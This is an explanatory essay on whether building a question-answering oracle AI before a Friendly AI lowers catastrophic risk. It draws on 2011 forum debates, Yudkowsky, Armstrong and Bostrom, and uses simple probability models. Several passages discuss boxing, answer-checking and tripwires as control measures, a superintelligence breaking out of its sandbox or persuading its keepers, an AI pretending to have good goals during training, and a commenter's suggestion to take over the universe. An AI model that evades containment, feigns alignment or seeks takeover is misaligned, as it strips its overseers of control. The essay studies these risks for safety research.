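# Building an oracle first or a Friendly AI directly: which path carries less risk?

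## What are the two paths, and how did the dispute begin?

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A Friendly AI is a very powerful AI whose goals are good enough that people could trust it to act on its own. For about twenty years, researchers and amateurs have argued over whether to build an oracle first. On the direct path, a team builds a Friendly AI without first building an oracle. On the oracle-first path, the team builds an oracle and uses its answers to help build the Friendly AI.

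Both sides expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans, and neither expects such machines to be safe by default. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) see no strong reason for human intelligence to be a ceiling, and they worry that a system well above it could steer the future according to flawed goals. They turned to oracles because the general problem of making such a system safe had proved harder than expected. The two sides disagree about which order of work is less likely to end in disaster.

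### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on the discussion site where much of the early argument took place, credits the name "oracle" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. EA Forum's *Oracle AI* gives the same attribution, but with an "apparently". Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". That exception is a large one, because an answer can change a great deal once somebody reads it and does what it recommends. They concluded only that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still potentially dangerous.

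An oracle is usually contrasted with an agent, an AI that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. Steve Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* gives sending emails and controlling machinery as examples of actions an agent might take but an oracle would not.

Bostrom also distinguished two kinds of AI that act. A genie carries out commands. Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, calls it a task-directed AI, one that pursues a series of limited goals set by its user. A sovereign pursues its own broad goals without waiting for orders. Suppose a city wants fewer traffic deaths. An oracle would list measures that the council could adopt or reject. A genie, on command, would retime the lights and redesign the junctions, then wait for the next command. A sovereign might do all of this without being asked, because it served its goals, and then move on to whatever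 served them next.

People often picture an oracle inside a "box", cut off from the outside world except for a narrow channel for questions and answers. According to Arbital, some writers treat the study of oracles and of boxed oracles as the same subject. The two ideas are separate, because the box is a precaution placed around a machine whose job is to answer questions.

A Friendly AI, as most people in the early dispute used the term, would be a sovereign. Its opposite is an unfriendly AI, a very powerful AI whose goals would lead it to destroy what people value, whether or not anyone meant it to. The capital F marks a technical term, and editors argued about whether to write "unFriendly" or "Unfriendly" to avoid confusion with ordinary friendliness (LessWrong, 2009). This line of work is now usually called "alignment", as in the title of MIRI's talk *AI Alignment*. The talk still lists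 keeping an AI's goals stable while it modifies itself as an open problem.

### What a Friendly AI has to get right

The term "Friendly AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the leading theorist at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In his view, a Friendly AI needs a correct statement of what is good and goals that persist as it improves itself.

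*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives examples of incorrectly stated goals. If builders give an AI the goal of having its reward button pressed, and users press the button whenever the AI pleases them, a powerful enough version might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. An AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

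Nine years later he went through the smile case step by step, in a conversation whose transcript MIRI (2014) published. While the AI is weak, it can make people smile only by making them happy. Its programmers watch this work ten thousand times and conclude that its goal is to make people happy. Once the AI can produce smiles directly, it does. The AI never confused smiles with happiness. The programmers misjudged which one it was pursuing, and nothing they could observe while it was weak would have revealed their mistake.

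Coherent extrapolated volition was the leading sketch of what a Friendly AI's goal should be. Yudkowsky introduced it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky used "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, the box he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

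He then extended the idea much further, saying that a person's volition should reflect what they would want after more thought and as the kind of person they wish to be. For example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a menace to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A calmer Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of his volition.

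Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI serving humanity as a whole act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up further together and were closer to the people we would like to be. It should act only where those wishes agree. A strong and settled preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 percent, so agreement is not decided by majority vote. As a precaution, the scheme would make it easier for our imagined wiser selves to forbid something than to command it, particularly where we could not follow their reasons. If the forecast of our wishes became too chaotic, a young Friendly AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

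This is a procedure for finding out what is good rather than a list of values. It was also far from being a program. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI does "something complicated" to turn knowledge about Fred into Fred's volition, and he called several of his measures ad hoc. He also warned that the content of Friendliness was the part of the problem people most enjoyed arguing about, but not the hardest part.

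The other requirement arises because a very capable AI is expected to rewrite its own code, perhaps many times. Any rewrite might alter the AI's goals, and every later version would inherit the change. In the conversation that MIRI published, Yudkowsky explained why he thought goals were more fragile than beliefs. If an AI comes to believe that things fall upward, its predictions fail, and the parts of the system that still work can detect the error. But if a tenth of its goals change, no prediction fails. In his phrase, "reality doesn’t bite back", so the other nine tenths have nothing to check the change against.

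His view of which requirement was harder seems to have changed. In 2004 he described keeping a well-specified goal fixed through self-modification as relatively straightforward in theory. He thought the hard part was designing a framework for goals that would not automatically wipe out the human species. By the later conversation, he expected 10 percent of the work to go into the top-level rule from which an AI derives its goals, and 90 percent into building the rest of the AI so that the rule would keep working throughout self-improvement. Coherent extrapolated volition was by then "off to the side" because it was too difficult to work on yet. The two breakdowns do not match exactly, but the change of emphasis matters for the oracle dispute because, in the best-known case for an oracle, the AI would still need stable goals but not a statement of what is good.

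### The exchange of 2011

The idea of asking an oracle for advice before doing anything drastic was already several years old. *Re: Passive AI*, a message sent to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, apparently in December 2005, suggested that it was better to ask a superintelligence what would happen if we did various things than to launch a world-transforming AI at once and hope for the best. The message acknowledged that whoever could question the oracle would hold great power, and that somebody might ask how best to destroy the world. But it argued that anyone unwise enough to ask dangerous questions would presumably build an unsafe AI directly if they had no oracle. It also suggested that persuading people to ask a few wise questions first would be easier than persuading them to build a Friendly AI.

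Yudkowsky criticized plans of this general kind in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He complained that people who imagine a strategy for safe AI tend to picture only the normal, desired course of events. That habit works well enough for throwing rocks, but badly for dealing with minds faster and smarter than one's own. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a report from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, still describes the oracle as a solution that people often propose, and describes the alternatives, including Yudkowsky's Friendly goals, as underdeveloped.

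In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev, posting on LessWrong as cousin_it, questioned one of two requirements that he understood Yudkowsky to hold. The first was to define "good" mathematically, and the second was to guarantee that the AI's goals would not change as it improved itself. Slepnev accepted the second as obviously necessary but was less sure about the first, because it seemed to demand a great deal that many tasks would never use. He asked, for example, whether an AI designing a faster and more efficient aeroplane has to understand that humans dislike being bored.

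He then asked readers which of two requests would be easier to formalise. The first was for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, on the condition that the AI stay in its box while it works. The second was to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He was asking only about relative difficulty, and he thought the proof was plainly easier. Some readers agreed, and at least one thought the difficulty of the two was of the same order of magnitude.

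The most consequential reply did not dispute that. A commenter answered that the aim had always been to make an agent that people could trust to build the future by itself, not just an AI that leaves people alive and does something useful. The commenter argued that a merely non-lethal AI would do nothing about the danger from other people's unfriendly AI. Perhaps somebody could build an oracle, but it would still carry a risk from unknown unknowns, so it was probably a bad idea even if it looked provably safe.

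Somebody pointed out that a Friendly AI also carries unknown unknowns, and probably more of them, because it is the more complex project. Someone replied that this was true, but that with a Friendly AI "you have a commensurate reason to take the risk" because the benefit is large enough to justify it. The next reply was that the oracle's builders have the same reason if the oracle is a stepping stone towards a Friendly AI. One could argue that building an oracle and then a Friendly AI carries more total risk than building the Friendly AI directly, but nobody could be sure how much the oracle would reduce the later risk.

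The participants in the thread did not settle that point. The sceptics doubted that an oracle could help, even in principle, with specifying morality. When asked why one could not simply tell it to explain how to build a Friendly AI, one sceptic replied that it would not know what you meant, and that you do not know what you mean either. A supporter of oracles said the stepping stone would make sense under three conditions: there is a useful AI that is provably not unfriendly, building it takes only some of the breakthroughs that a Friendly AI requires, and it gives its owners extra leverage, for instance by solving protein folding, which would bring the prestige and money to hire the best researchers. The reply was that such a system was just barely possible, but that a slightly different mixture of the same ingredients would destroy the universe. The supporter thought nobody had backed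 up that claim.

Others wanted neither path in its pure form. One commenter expected specialised expert systems and forecasting programs to arrive before either oracles or full machine intelligence. The commenter welcomed this, arguing that people are less likely to mishandle the transition if machines replace the brain's functions one at a time rather than all at once.

### The direct path as its holders put it

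One participant in the 2011 discussion traced the demand for a full Friendly AI to the danger that someone, somewhere, would build a powerful AI that is not safe. People could try to stop everyone in the world from doing so, or they could build a safe and powerful one first. The participant argued that the first plan requires a worldwide law that nobody can enforce, while the second requires only being very good at technology. Another participant read the plan to build first as "take over the world" and thought it utterly foolish.

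Yudkowsky gave his own account in the 2013 conversation mentioned above. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because he and two friends kept telling each other that MIRI's strategy was bad. The friends were the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and that he did not expect that to change, "so our mission: just go do it". The strategy was to gather people who could map the theoretical problems that had to be solved before a Friendly AI could be built, and to find the money to pay them.

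He had little hope of making some random AI project safe by handing it a set of results thirty years later, when it was on the verge of destroying the world. The successful project did not have to be at MIRI, he said, but its members would have to work with extreme concern for safety from the start. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, compared this with autopilot software, whose designers choose a different architecture from the start because they need guarantees about how it will behave. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, which no one would design with safety in mind.

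Some of Yudkowsky's reasoning counts directly against building another kind of AI first. He thought that a team starting with a design for a Friendly AI would find many places in it where almost any method would work. He was "much gloomier" about a team that starts with whatever works and then tries to add Friendliness. He thought someone might salvage pieces of an existing AI but probably could not convert its overall architecture.

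The critics at the meeting did not accept that safety had to come at the very beginning. Steinhardt said that the more technical safety work people do in advance, the later in a system's development they can add safety. Building it in from the start takes the least technical work, he said, but far more persuasion of the people who build AI. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous merely because it contained, say, a vision module whose inner workings nobody understood. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute from outside the meeting, suggests why someone might choose such a hard route. If the first general AI is almost certain to improve itself explosively, and only a mathematically designed one could stay Friendly, then working on pure theory makes sense even with a low chance of finishing first, because the other approaches end in death anyway.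 The critique supports desperate projects but objects to choosing a strategy that one believes to be impossible.

Yudkowsky did allow one thing close to an oracle. He said that if part of the system only produces proofs, its builders need not care how it finds them, as long as that part is not a hostile superintelligence that can break out of its sandbox and destroy the rest of the system.

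## How can the risks of the two paths be compared?

In 2011, a commenter wrote that a Friendly AI comes with a "commensurate reason" to take the risk, meaning that a danger this large needs a comparably large payoff to justify it. The comment leaves open whether an oracle or a Friendly AI is riskier, so it doesn't support the claim that the two are about equally dangerous.

### Whether a risk is worth taking

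A plan's benefit and its probability of failure are separate matters, and a plan has to be acceptable on both. A surgeon may have an excellent reason to attempt an operation that kills one patient in five if the patient will otherwise die, but no good reason to attempt one that kills one in a thousand to remove a freckle. The first operation is better justified, even though it is two hundred times as dangerous.

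A team that builds an oracle for its own sake may well fail the test of payoff, since the oracle does nothing about an unfriendly AI built elsewhere. One commenter under Slepnev's post, *how much friendliness is enough*, argued that anyone who can build a self-improving AI, keep its goals stable and constrain it should concentrate on taking over the universe, because other people will probably make the same discovery and can't be counted on to be friendly.

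Suppose civilisation has a 40 percent chance of surviving the arrival of powerful AI, mostly because somebody may build an unfriendly one. If a team builds an oracle that has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and otherwise leaves those odds unchanged, the chance of survival falls to 38 percent (0.95 × 0.40). The oracle's benefits, such as better aeroplanes, have to be worth those two percentage points.

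If the team means to use the oracle's answers to build a Friendly AI, the oracle has to raise the chance of success from 40 percent to a little over 42 percent to offset its own risk. Any increase beyond that is a net gain. The reply in the thread was therefore right that the builders of a stepping stone have the same reason to take risks as the builders of a Friendly AI, but only to the extent that the oracle improves the odds of final success.

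### The break-even condition

Nobody in the thread wrote the comparison out. A simple model of it needs four probabilities:

- f, the direct risk, is the chance that the direct path ends in catastrophe. It includes the chance that somebody else's unfriendly AI arrives first.
- o, the oracle risk, is the chance that building and running the oracle causes a catastrophe.
- g, the interval risk, is the chance of a catastrophe from some other cause after the oracle exists and before a Friendly AI does.
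- r, the remaining risk, is the chance that the Friendly AI project fails catastrophically even with the oracle's help.

Both g and r are conditional. The interval risk, g, applies only if the oracle has not caused a catastrophe, and the remaining risk, r, applies only if the world has also come through the interval without one. The value of o depends on whether a safe oracle is easier to build than a Friendly AI, g depends on what everyone else does in the meantime, and r depends on what an oracle could contribute to the Friendly AI's design.

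If success means avoiding catastrophe at every stage, the chances of success are:

Direct path: 1 − f

Oracle-first path: (1 − o)(1 − g)(1 − r)

The oracle-first path is safer when its product is the larger number, which rearranges to a condition on r:

r < 1 − (1 − f) / ((1 − o)(1 − g))

If o and g are each 0.1, the chance of reaching the final stage is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. (The numbers here and below are illustrations, not estimates.) If f is 0.5, the oracle must bring the remaining risk below about 0.38 for the oracle-first path to be safer, which is demanding but not outlandish. If f is only 0.1, no oracle is good enough, because even one that removed all the remaining risk would leave the oracle-first path with a 0.81 chance of success, against 0.90 for the direct path.

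The table keeps o and g at 0.1 and varies only the direct risk.

| Direct risk f | r must fall below | Share of the direct risk the oracle must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | impossible | – |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 3% |

If the direct path's chance of failure, f, is below 0.19, the oracle-first path cannot be safer, because the stages before its final one already carry a risk of 0.19. Above that level, the amount the oracle must help to make up for this added risk falls quickly as f rises. Before counting that help, the extra stages reduce any chance of success by 19 percent, which takes 17 percentage points off a 90 percent chance but less than two off a 10 percent chance.

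Pessimists about the direct path therefore have more reason to want an oracle than optimists do, yet in the early dispute the people most opposed to oracles were also among the most worried about Friendly AI. Suppose a pessimist puts f at 0.9 and thinks an oracle could reduce the remaining risk to 0.5. The oracle-first path is then safer if the chance of getting through the earlier stages is above 20 percent, so it would be the better choice even if the oracle project had a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

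A consistent pessimist who rejects oracles has to believe either that an oracle would hardly help or that building one is close to fatal. The sceptics of 2011 believed both. The objection depends entirely on these claims about r and o. The difficulty of Friendly AI, taken alone, is a reason to build an oracle first.

Extreme pessimism also makes the condition suspiciously easy to meet. At f = 0.99, with o and g still at 0.1, the oracle has to remove only about a quarter of a percentage point of risk. In their critique *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala remark that an intuitive estimate of "99%" really means "70%". They were discussing the chance that a loosely designed AI would explode into an unfriendly one, but the advice applies to f too. At f = 0.7, the oracle has to remove seven percentage points, about thirty times as much.

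### Two dangerous transitions

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) worked through a very similar problem, with whole brain emulation as the first step instead of an oracle. Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Many people expected it to be the gentler route to machine intelligence. According to Anna Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, the vast majority of workshop participants thought so in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit.

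Salamon described several ways emulation could help. People already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could make the first step safer by choosing carefully whom to emulate and designing institutions that give the emulations good incentives. Emulations could also run fast and in many copies, which would make the next step safer by making it easier to monitor the less humanlike AIs that came later.

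Bostrom pointed out, however, that a world that gets emulations first still has AI ahead of it. A world that gets AI first might go through only one upheaval, because mature AI would make emulations obsolete. In an endnote, he writes the total chance of failure as p1 + (1 − p1)p2, where p1 and p2 are the chances of failing at each step, "since one can fail terminally only once". The chance of success is therefore (1 − p1)(1 − p2), which is the oracle-first formula without the interval.

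He made generous assumptions about how much the first step might help with the second. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and its emulations are cooperative, patient and 100,000 times faster than a human brain. They could then spend the equivalent of fifty thousand years on the problem of controlling AI before a competitor appeared. He concluded that the arrival of AI would probably be less dangerous if emulation came first. But after adding the danger of emulation itself, he found it very unclear which order was safer overall. He thought emulation first should appeal only to somebody "quite pessimistic" about humanity's ability to manage AI directly. The break-even table leads to the same conclusion, though he reached it without using numbers.

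Two complications he discusses have counterparts for oracles. A push towards emulation might instead produce what he calls neuromorphic AI, which borrows pieces of the brain's design but lacks human motives and works in ways nobody fully understands. Work on an oracle might similarly give somebody the parts for an agent, which adds to o if the oracle's own builders make the agent and to g if others do. The second complication is that a first step is more dangerous if it comes suddenly. He doubted that emulation would arrive more gradually than AI, and reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 27*, mention a reason to expect unusually abrupt progress on emulation.

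Bostrom also mentions an argument for taking on a smaller challenge first, even if the first technology is no help with the next. A world that had to deal with nanotechnology, for example, might build better institutions and learn to coordinate, and so use the lesser challenge as a "footstool" for the greater one. He thought one would have to assess such arguments case by case, and he leaned towards developing superintelligence before nanotechnology. Applied to oracles, the argument would mean that r could fall even if every answer were worthless, because the builders and their governments would have gained some practice.

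Emulation and AI are different technologies, though, and could go wrong for different reasons. An oracle and a Friendly AI would share much of their machinery, and the same people might well build both.

### When one flaw sinks both projects

The examples so far treat each risk as a known number, but nobody knows how hard it is to make a powerful AI safe. If it is very hard, both the oracle and the Friendly AI are riskier.

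Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. The oracle risk is 0.02 and the direct risk 0.2 if it is easy, and 0.3 and 0.8 if it is hard. Suppose also that g is zero, which leaves out the interval. The table gives the chance of success in each case and on average.

| | Easy | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| Oracle that gives no help | 0.784 | 0.140 | 0.462 |
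| Oracle that halves the later risk only in the easy case | 0.882 | 0.140 | 0.511 |
| Oracle that halves the later risk only in the hard case | 0.784 | 0.420 | 0.602 |

The first comparison assumes that the oracle gives no help. The average oracle risk is 0.16 and the average direct risk is 0.5, so treating them as independent gives a 42 percent chance of success (0.84 × 0.5). The true figure is 46.2 percent, because oracles go wrong mostly in the hard case, where the Friendly AI would probably have failed anyway. Building a safe oracle is therefore evidence against the hard case, and a team that has done so should raise its estimated chance of success with the Friendly AI from 50 to 55 percent before asking the oracle anything.

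Multiplying the averages can make the wrong path look safer. For the oracle that helps only in the easy case, it gives 0.84 × 0.55, or 0.462 again, so the direct path appears safer. A case-by-case calculation shows that the oracle path is slightly safer. If oracles failed only where the Friendly AI was certain to fail too, building an oracle first would add no risk.

Help is worth far more in the hard case because there is more risk to remove: halving a risk of 0.8 removes 40 percentage points, while halving a risk of 0.2 removes 10. But help in the hard case is also harder to believe in. If making AI safe is very difficult, the oracle's advice on how to do it is less trustworthy, and people are less able to tell good advice from bad. A supporter who imagines the oracle rescuing a desperate project is assuming the 0.602 figure, when the evidence might support only the 0.511 figure.

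Correlation helps the oracle-first path here because the stages come one after another and any single failure is fatal. It hurts when people stack several protections on one system and disaster requires all of them to fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten protections that each have a 0.1 chance of failing. If the protections are independent, they all fail together once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail one time in ten, and nine of them add no safety. If a project instead has to survive ten such risks in a row, it gets through 35 percent of the time when the risks are independent and 90 percent of the time when they are perfectly correlated.

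In a comment under the post by Fox and Sotala, Yudkowsky argued for strictness on the grounds that small risks accumulate over repeated modifications. A self-improving AI might modify itself a billion times. If each modification has an independent chance p of warping its goals, the goals survive n modifications with probability (1 − p)^n. At one chance in a billion per modification, they survive a billion modifications about 37 percent of the time. At one in a hundred million, they survive less than once in 20,000. He wanted a method that stops the chances from being independent, so that one sound piece of reasoning covers every modification, rather than one that makes each chance a little smaller. This would replace a billion small risks with a single large one, the risk that the reasoning is wrong. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* raises this concern, arguing that a proof of Friendliness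 may contain a mistake and that any real implementation will involve compromises the proof does not cover.

An oracle can also serve as a safeguard. If the team asks it to look for flaws in the design of the Friendly AI, a disaster happens only if the team makes an error and the oracle misses it. Correlation between these two failures then raises the risk. In the same discussion, one commenter argued that several imperfect layers of security must be harder to beat than any one of them, unless their failures are perfectly correlated. Another replied that a mind above the human level would find a single weakness that no human had thought of, so perfect correlation was "a virtual certainty". The first objected that this ascribed magical powers to the AI, and gave up on the conversation. Neither had evidence about how much the failures of real methods overlap.

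Dung and Mai began such a comparison by judging which of seven general conditions might cause each of seven AI safety methods to fail. They concluded that training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could be undermined by an AI that pretends to have good goals early in its training, or by a task on which judging the work is not much easier than doing it. Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, was the method closest to an oracle and shared few of these weaknesses. Its main weakness was that it would probably be less capable than its rivals for some time, so developers would be tempted not to use it.

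Their scores are judgements rather than measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. Still, it suggests that how an oracle is built matters in ways that the value of r alone doesn't show. An oracle trained by the same methods as the Friendly AI is likely to miss the same flaws. One built on different principles could be a better checker even if it made more mistakes overall, because its mistakes would be different. However, success with such an oracle would also be weaker evidence that the Friendly AI will work.

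### Not knowing how much an oracle would help

Either side can try to use the uncertainty about r to support its case. An enthusiast may say that the oracle might be enormously helpful, while a sceptic may say that it would be reckless to run a definite risk for an uncertain benefit.

In the model, uncertainty about the remaining risk, r, does not by itself favour either path. The chance of success falls linearly as r rises, so if r is independent of the other risks, only its average matters. For example, an oracle that is equally likely to leave a risk of 0.1 or 0.6 is as good as one that is certain to leave a risk of 0.35. In both cases, once a safe oracle exists and the interval has passed, the chance of success is 65 percent.

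Uncertainty about the remaining risk, r, becomes valuable if the team can see what the oracle delivers before deciding whether to go on. Suppose the team has a fallback with a 0.5 chance of success, perhaps a slower project that does not rely on the oracle's advice, and that r is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6. If r turns out to be 0.1, the team continues and has a 0.9 chance of success. If it turns out to be 0.6, continuing would give only a 0.4 chance, so the team switches to the fallback. The option to switch raises the average chance of success from 0.65 to 0.70. Wider uncertainty raises it further. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 0.7, the average risk is unchanged but the chance of success becomes 0.75.

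All this assumes that the team can tell a helpful oracle from an unhelpful one. If the team's assessment is right only 90 percent of the time, half the gain disappears and the chance of success is 0.675. At 80 percent accuracy, the whole gain disappears. A bad assessment then leaves the oracle's plan with a 0.5 chance of success, the same as the fallback, so the team has no reason to act on it. The team would also be assessing advice from a system more intelligent than its own members.

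A team would also have to be willing to stop. In the comments on Fox and Sotala's post, Yudkowsky acknowledged that tripwires and human monitors have some use, because they might reveal that an approach is unsafe in time to abandon it. But he expected people to detect a problem, correct it and announce that the AI was back on track. He called this suicide that people think "might have an 80% chance of working". The 0.65 figure applies to a team that patches the problem and continues, even if it had planned to stop.

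The fallback may not keep its value either. By the time the team gives up on the oracle's advice, rivals may have their own oracles, and a project that was worth 0.5 at the start may be worth much less. A team on the direct path can also stop, provided it discovers that its design is bad before switching the machine on. The oracle-first path therefore has an advantage here only to the extent that it provides the evidence earlier or from a less dangerous machine.

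### What the four probabilities leave out

The model is too crude because it counts every outcome short of catastrophe as a success, and outcomes can differ enormously in value even if no one dies. A commenter on Fox and Sotala's post asked whether layers of security could guard against a subtle mistake in the AI's goals that left humanity with a tenth of the value it might have had. The model would count that outcome as a success, even though in expected value it is as bad as a 90 percent chance of losing everything.

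The post by Fox and Sotala contains the argument that if there is only a 10 percent chance of achieving 100 percent safety, it is better to try a strategy that promises only 40 percent safety but has a 40 percent chance of achieving it. Multiplying the chance of success by the degree of safety gives 0.10 for the first strategy and 0.16 for the second. Fox and Sotala were comparing pure theory with rough safety measures for imperfect AIs, not a Friendly AI with an oracle, but one can similarly argue for oracles by accepting a less perfect aim in exchange for a better chance of reaching it.

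Yudkowsky replied by questioning the inputs. He wrote that he had seen many ideas that their inventors thought might have a 40 percent chance of working and that he knew had none. In his view, people who are content with 40 percent never examine the problem closely enough to discover that their real chance is zero. On the post's own figures, the rough strategy stays ahead until its chance of being achieved drops below 25 percent, so it can survive a fair amount of overconfidence, but not as much as he alleged. The values of o and r could also be hopeful guesses, since nothing in the formula prevents this.

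Some failures are harmless in themselves, as a project may run out of money or produce a machine that does not work. After such a failure on the direct path, the world still faces whatever AI somebody else builds, so f has to include the danger from rivals. On the oracle-first path, a safe but useless oracle leaves the team roughly where it began, with r close to f, but several years later.

How much those years matter depends partly on whose interests count. Bostrom considers the standpoint of people now alive, who might live far longer if superintelligence arrives in time and goes well. If 1 percent of them die each year, and the risk of extinction from superintelligence is 20 percent, then getting it one year sooner might be worth letting that risk rise to 21 percent. At that rate, a five-year oracle stage would have to lower the risk of extinction by about five percentage points to leave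 them no worse off. For someone who cares about all future generations, the delay itself matters very little compared with whether it makes the world safer or more dangerous.

The order of work might also affect the size of a catastrophe. The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) starts from the assumption that AI threatens humanity's existence and argues against safety work, using the example of a doomed rock climber. If the climber will eventually fall, better protection only means falling from higher up. Similarly, a safety measure that postpones failure until the system is more powerful may increase the expected harm. An oracle could have this effect if it helped a flawed project avoid early accidents that would have stopped it. The argument depends on failure being close to inevitable, and someone who believes that has little reason to take either path.

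There may be alternatives to both paths. A government might forbid both projects, or developers might build only narrower tools while they learned more. Such an option has its own chance of success, and either path is worth taking only if its chance is higher. This comparison matters most to pessimists, who otherwise have the strongest case for an oracle. If f is 0.9, r is 0.7 and the two earlier risks are 0.1 each, the direct path succeeds 10 percent of the time and the oracle-first path 24 percent, which is clearly better but still means catastrophe about three times out of four.

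## Is a safe oracle easier to build than a Friendly AI?

The sceptics of 2011 thought the oracle risk, o, was very high. That judgement depends on whether, and by how much, a safe oracle is easier to build than a Friendly AI.

A safe oracle should be no harder to build than a Friendly AI, because anyone who could build an AI trustworthy enough to act on its own could presumably tell it to stay confined and answer questions. People disagree about whether an oracle would be easier to build, and by how much.

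### Why an oracle might be easier

An oracle has a narrower job than a Friendly AI. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion paper to *Thinking inside the box*. He thought people know roughly what they want from an oracle, which is that it stay in its box, tell the truth and not plot against them. A Friendly AI has to get right everything that people value. Some present-day plans rest on a similar hope. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) describes a scheme to build an AI that is at least expert in AI research, have it solve the alignment problem, and only then deploy a general AI. The reasoning is that the research AI might be easier to make safe because its task is narrower, but the post rejects the scheme.

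People who disagree about values might still agree about what an oracle should do. In 2011 Armstrong illustrated this with an imaginary television debate between Hitler and Gandhi. The moderator asks what each would want from a superintelligence that could act by itself, and gets two endless, incompatible lists. Asked the same about an oracle, both say it should stay inside the box and answer questions accurately.

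Armstrong's paper uses the example to estimate difficulty in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The values of libertarians, communists, Kantians and everyone else would take a great deal of code to describe, and any group building an autonomous AI it considered safe would have to include most of its own values. An oracle needs none of this, so Armstrong concluded that safe general AI is "many orders of magnitude harder" to build than a safe oracle, though he added that readers need not take the argument too literally.

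A task that is short to describe isn't necessarily easy. "Cure cancer" is a very short description of a very hard task. "Answer questions accurately" is short in English partly because the listener already knows what a question is and which facts the person asking would want to hear. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed goal for a Friendly AI, can also be described briefly without listing anyone's values. Armstrong's critics pointed out that Hitler and Gandhi could have agreed on "obey my commands", which would not make an obedient superintelligence safe. Armstrong replied that a safe servant would have to follow the intentions behind its orders and extend them sensibly to unusual cases. He guessed that such a servant would have to be a Friendly AI and that a safe oracle would not, but he called this a judgement call.

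The example works better as a point about politics. Rivals who plan to build oracles can cooperate on safety because each wants the same behaviour from their own machine, whereas rivals who plan to build autonomous AIs want to give them different goals. But Gandhi would still want Hitler's oracle to refuse certain questions.

An oracle can also do its whole job from inside a box, unlike a Friendly AI that acts in the world. Armstrong accepted that physical barriers do nothing to stop a superintelligence from persuading people, but he still considered it "a definite achievement" to keep one away from anything it could use for manufacturing. Developers can then limit the information that passes in and out, check the machine's behaviour, and try to shape its motives.

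We can calculate how much assurance one of these checks gives. Armstrong suggested asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and testing a random sample of the answers, chosen after the oracle has given them. If 1,000 tested answers are all sound, the testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 answers are bad. That would be an excellent record for a human consultant, but an oracle that has answered 100,000 questions could still have given nearly 300 bad answers, and one might be enough for a disaster. The method also provides no direct evidence about the questions that people could never have solved alone, which are the main reason to want a superintelligent oracle.

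Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that accuracy and containment are "strictly simpler" problems than AI safety in general.

### Yudkowsky's case against the shortcut

Three years before the Hitler and Gandhi example, Yudkowsky had argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that trying to avoid the problem of Friendly AI by building an oracle leads back to the same problem. He goes through the proposals people typically make, beginning with the idea that an oracle would not need goals because it would "just answer questions".

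He replied that an oracle needs goals to think. To produce superintelligent answers, it has to decide what to learn, extract what matters from its data, pick one answer from a vast number of possibilities, and improve its own code. Each of these is a search for a rare good result, and a search needs some standard of success. He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice wanting anything, though the answer took a whole brain and a carefully engineered watch.

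A machine with the goal of answering questions has reasons to acquire information and to make itself more capable. The goal could also go wrong much as the goal of making people smile could. Yudkowsky imagined a universe filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and receive answers that take little time or effort to produce.

A later commenter objected that useful behaviour is not evidence of a goal. A kettle boils water because it can't do anything else, and a search engine is complicated but has no goals. When a complicated machine does only one job, nobody can tell from the outside whether it lacks other abilities or is a general problem-solver restrained by a goal. The objection is sound, since plenty of machines answer questions without goals, but it leaves open whether a superintelligent machine could. That depends on the details of its design.

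People who accept that an oracle needs a goal often suggest that it should affect the world only through its answers, which sounds far simpler than coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky objected that a computer can't avoid affecting the world in other ways. A spinning hard drive moves nearby objects by the width of a neutron, and chaotic physics can magnify tiny disturbances into large ones. If the AI assigns infinite negative value to any such effect, and every option has even a minute chance of causing one, then every option has an expected value of minus infinity and the AI has no basis for choosing between them.

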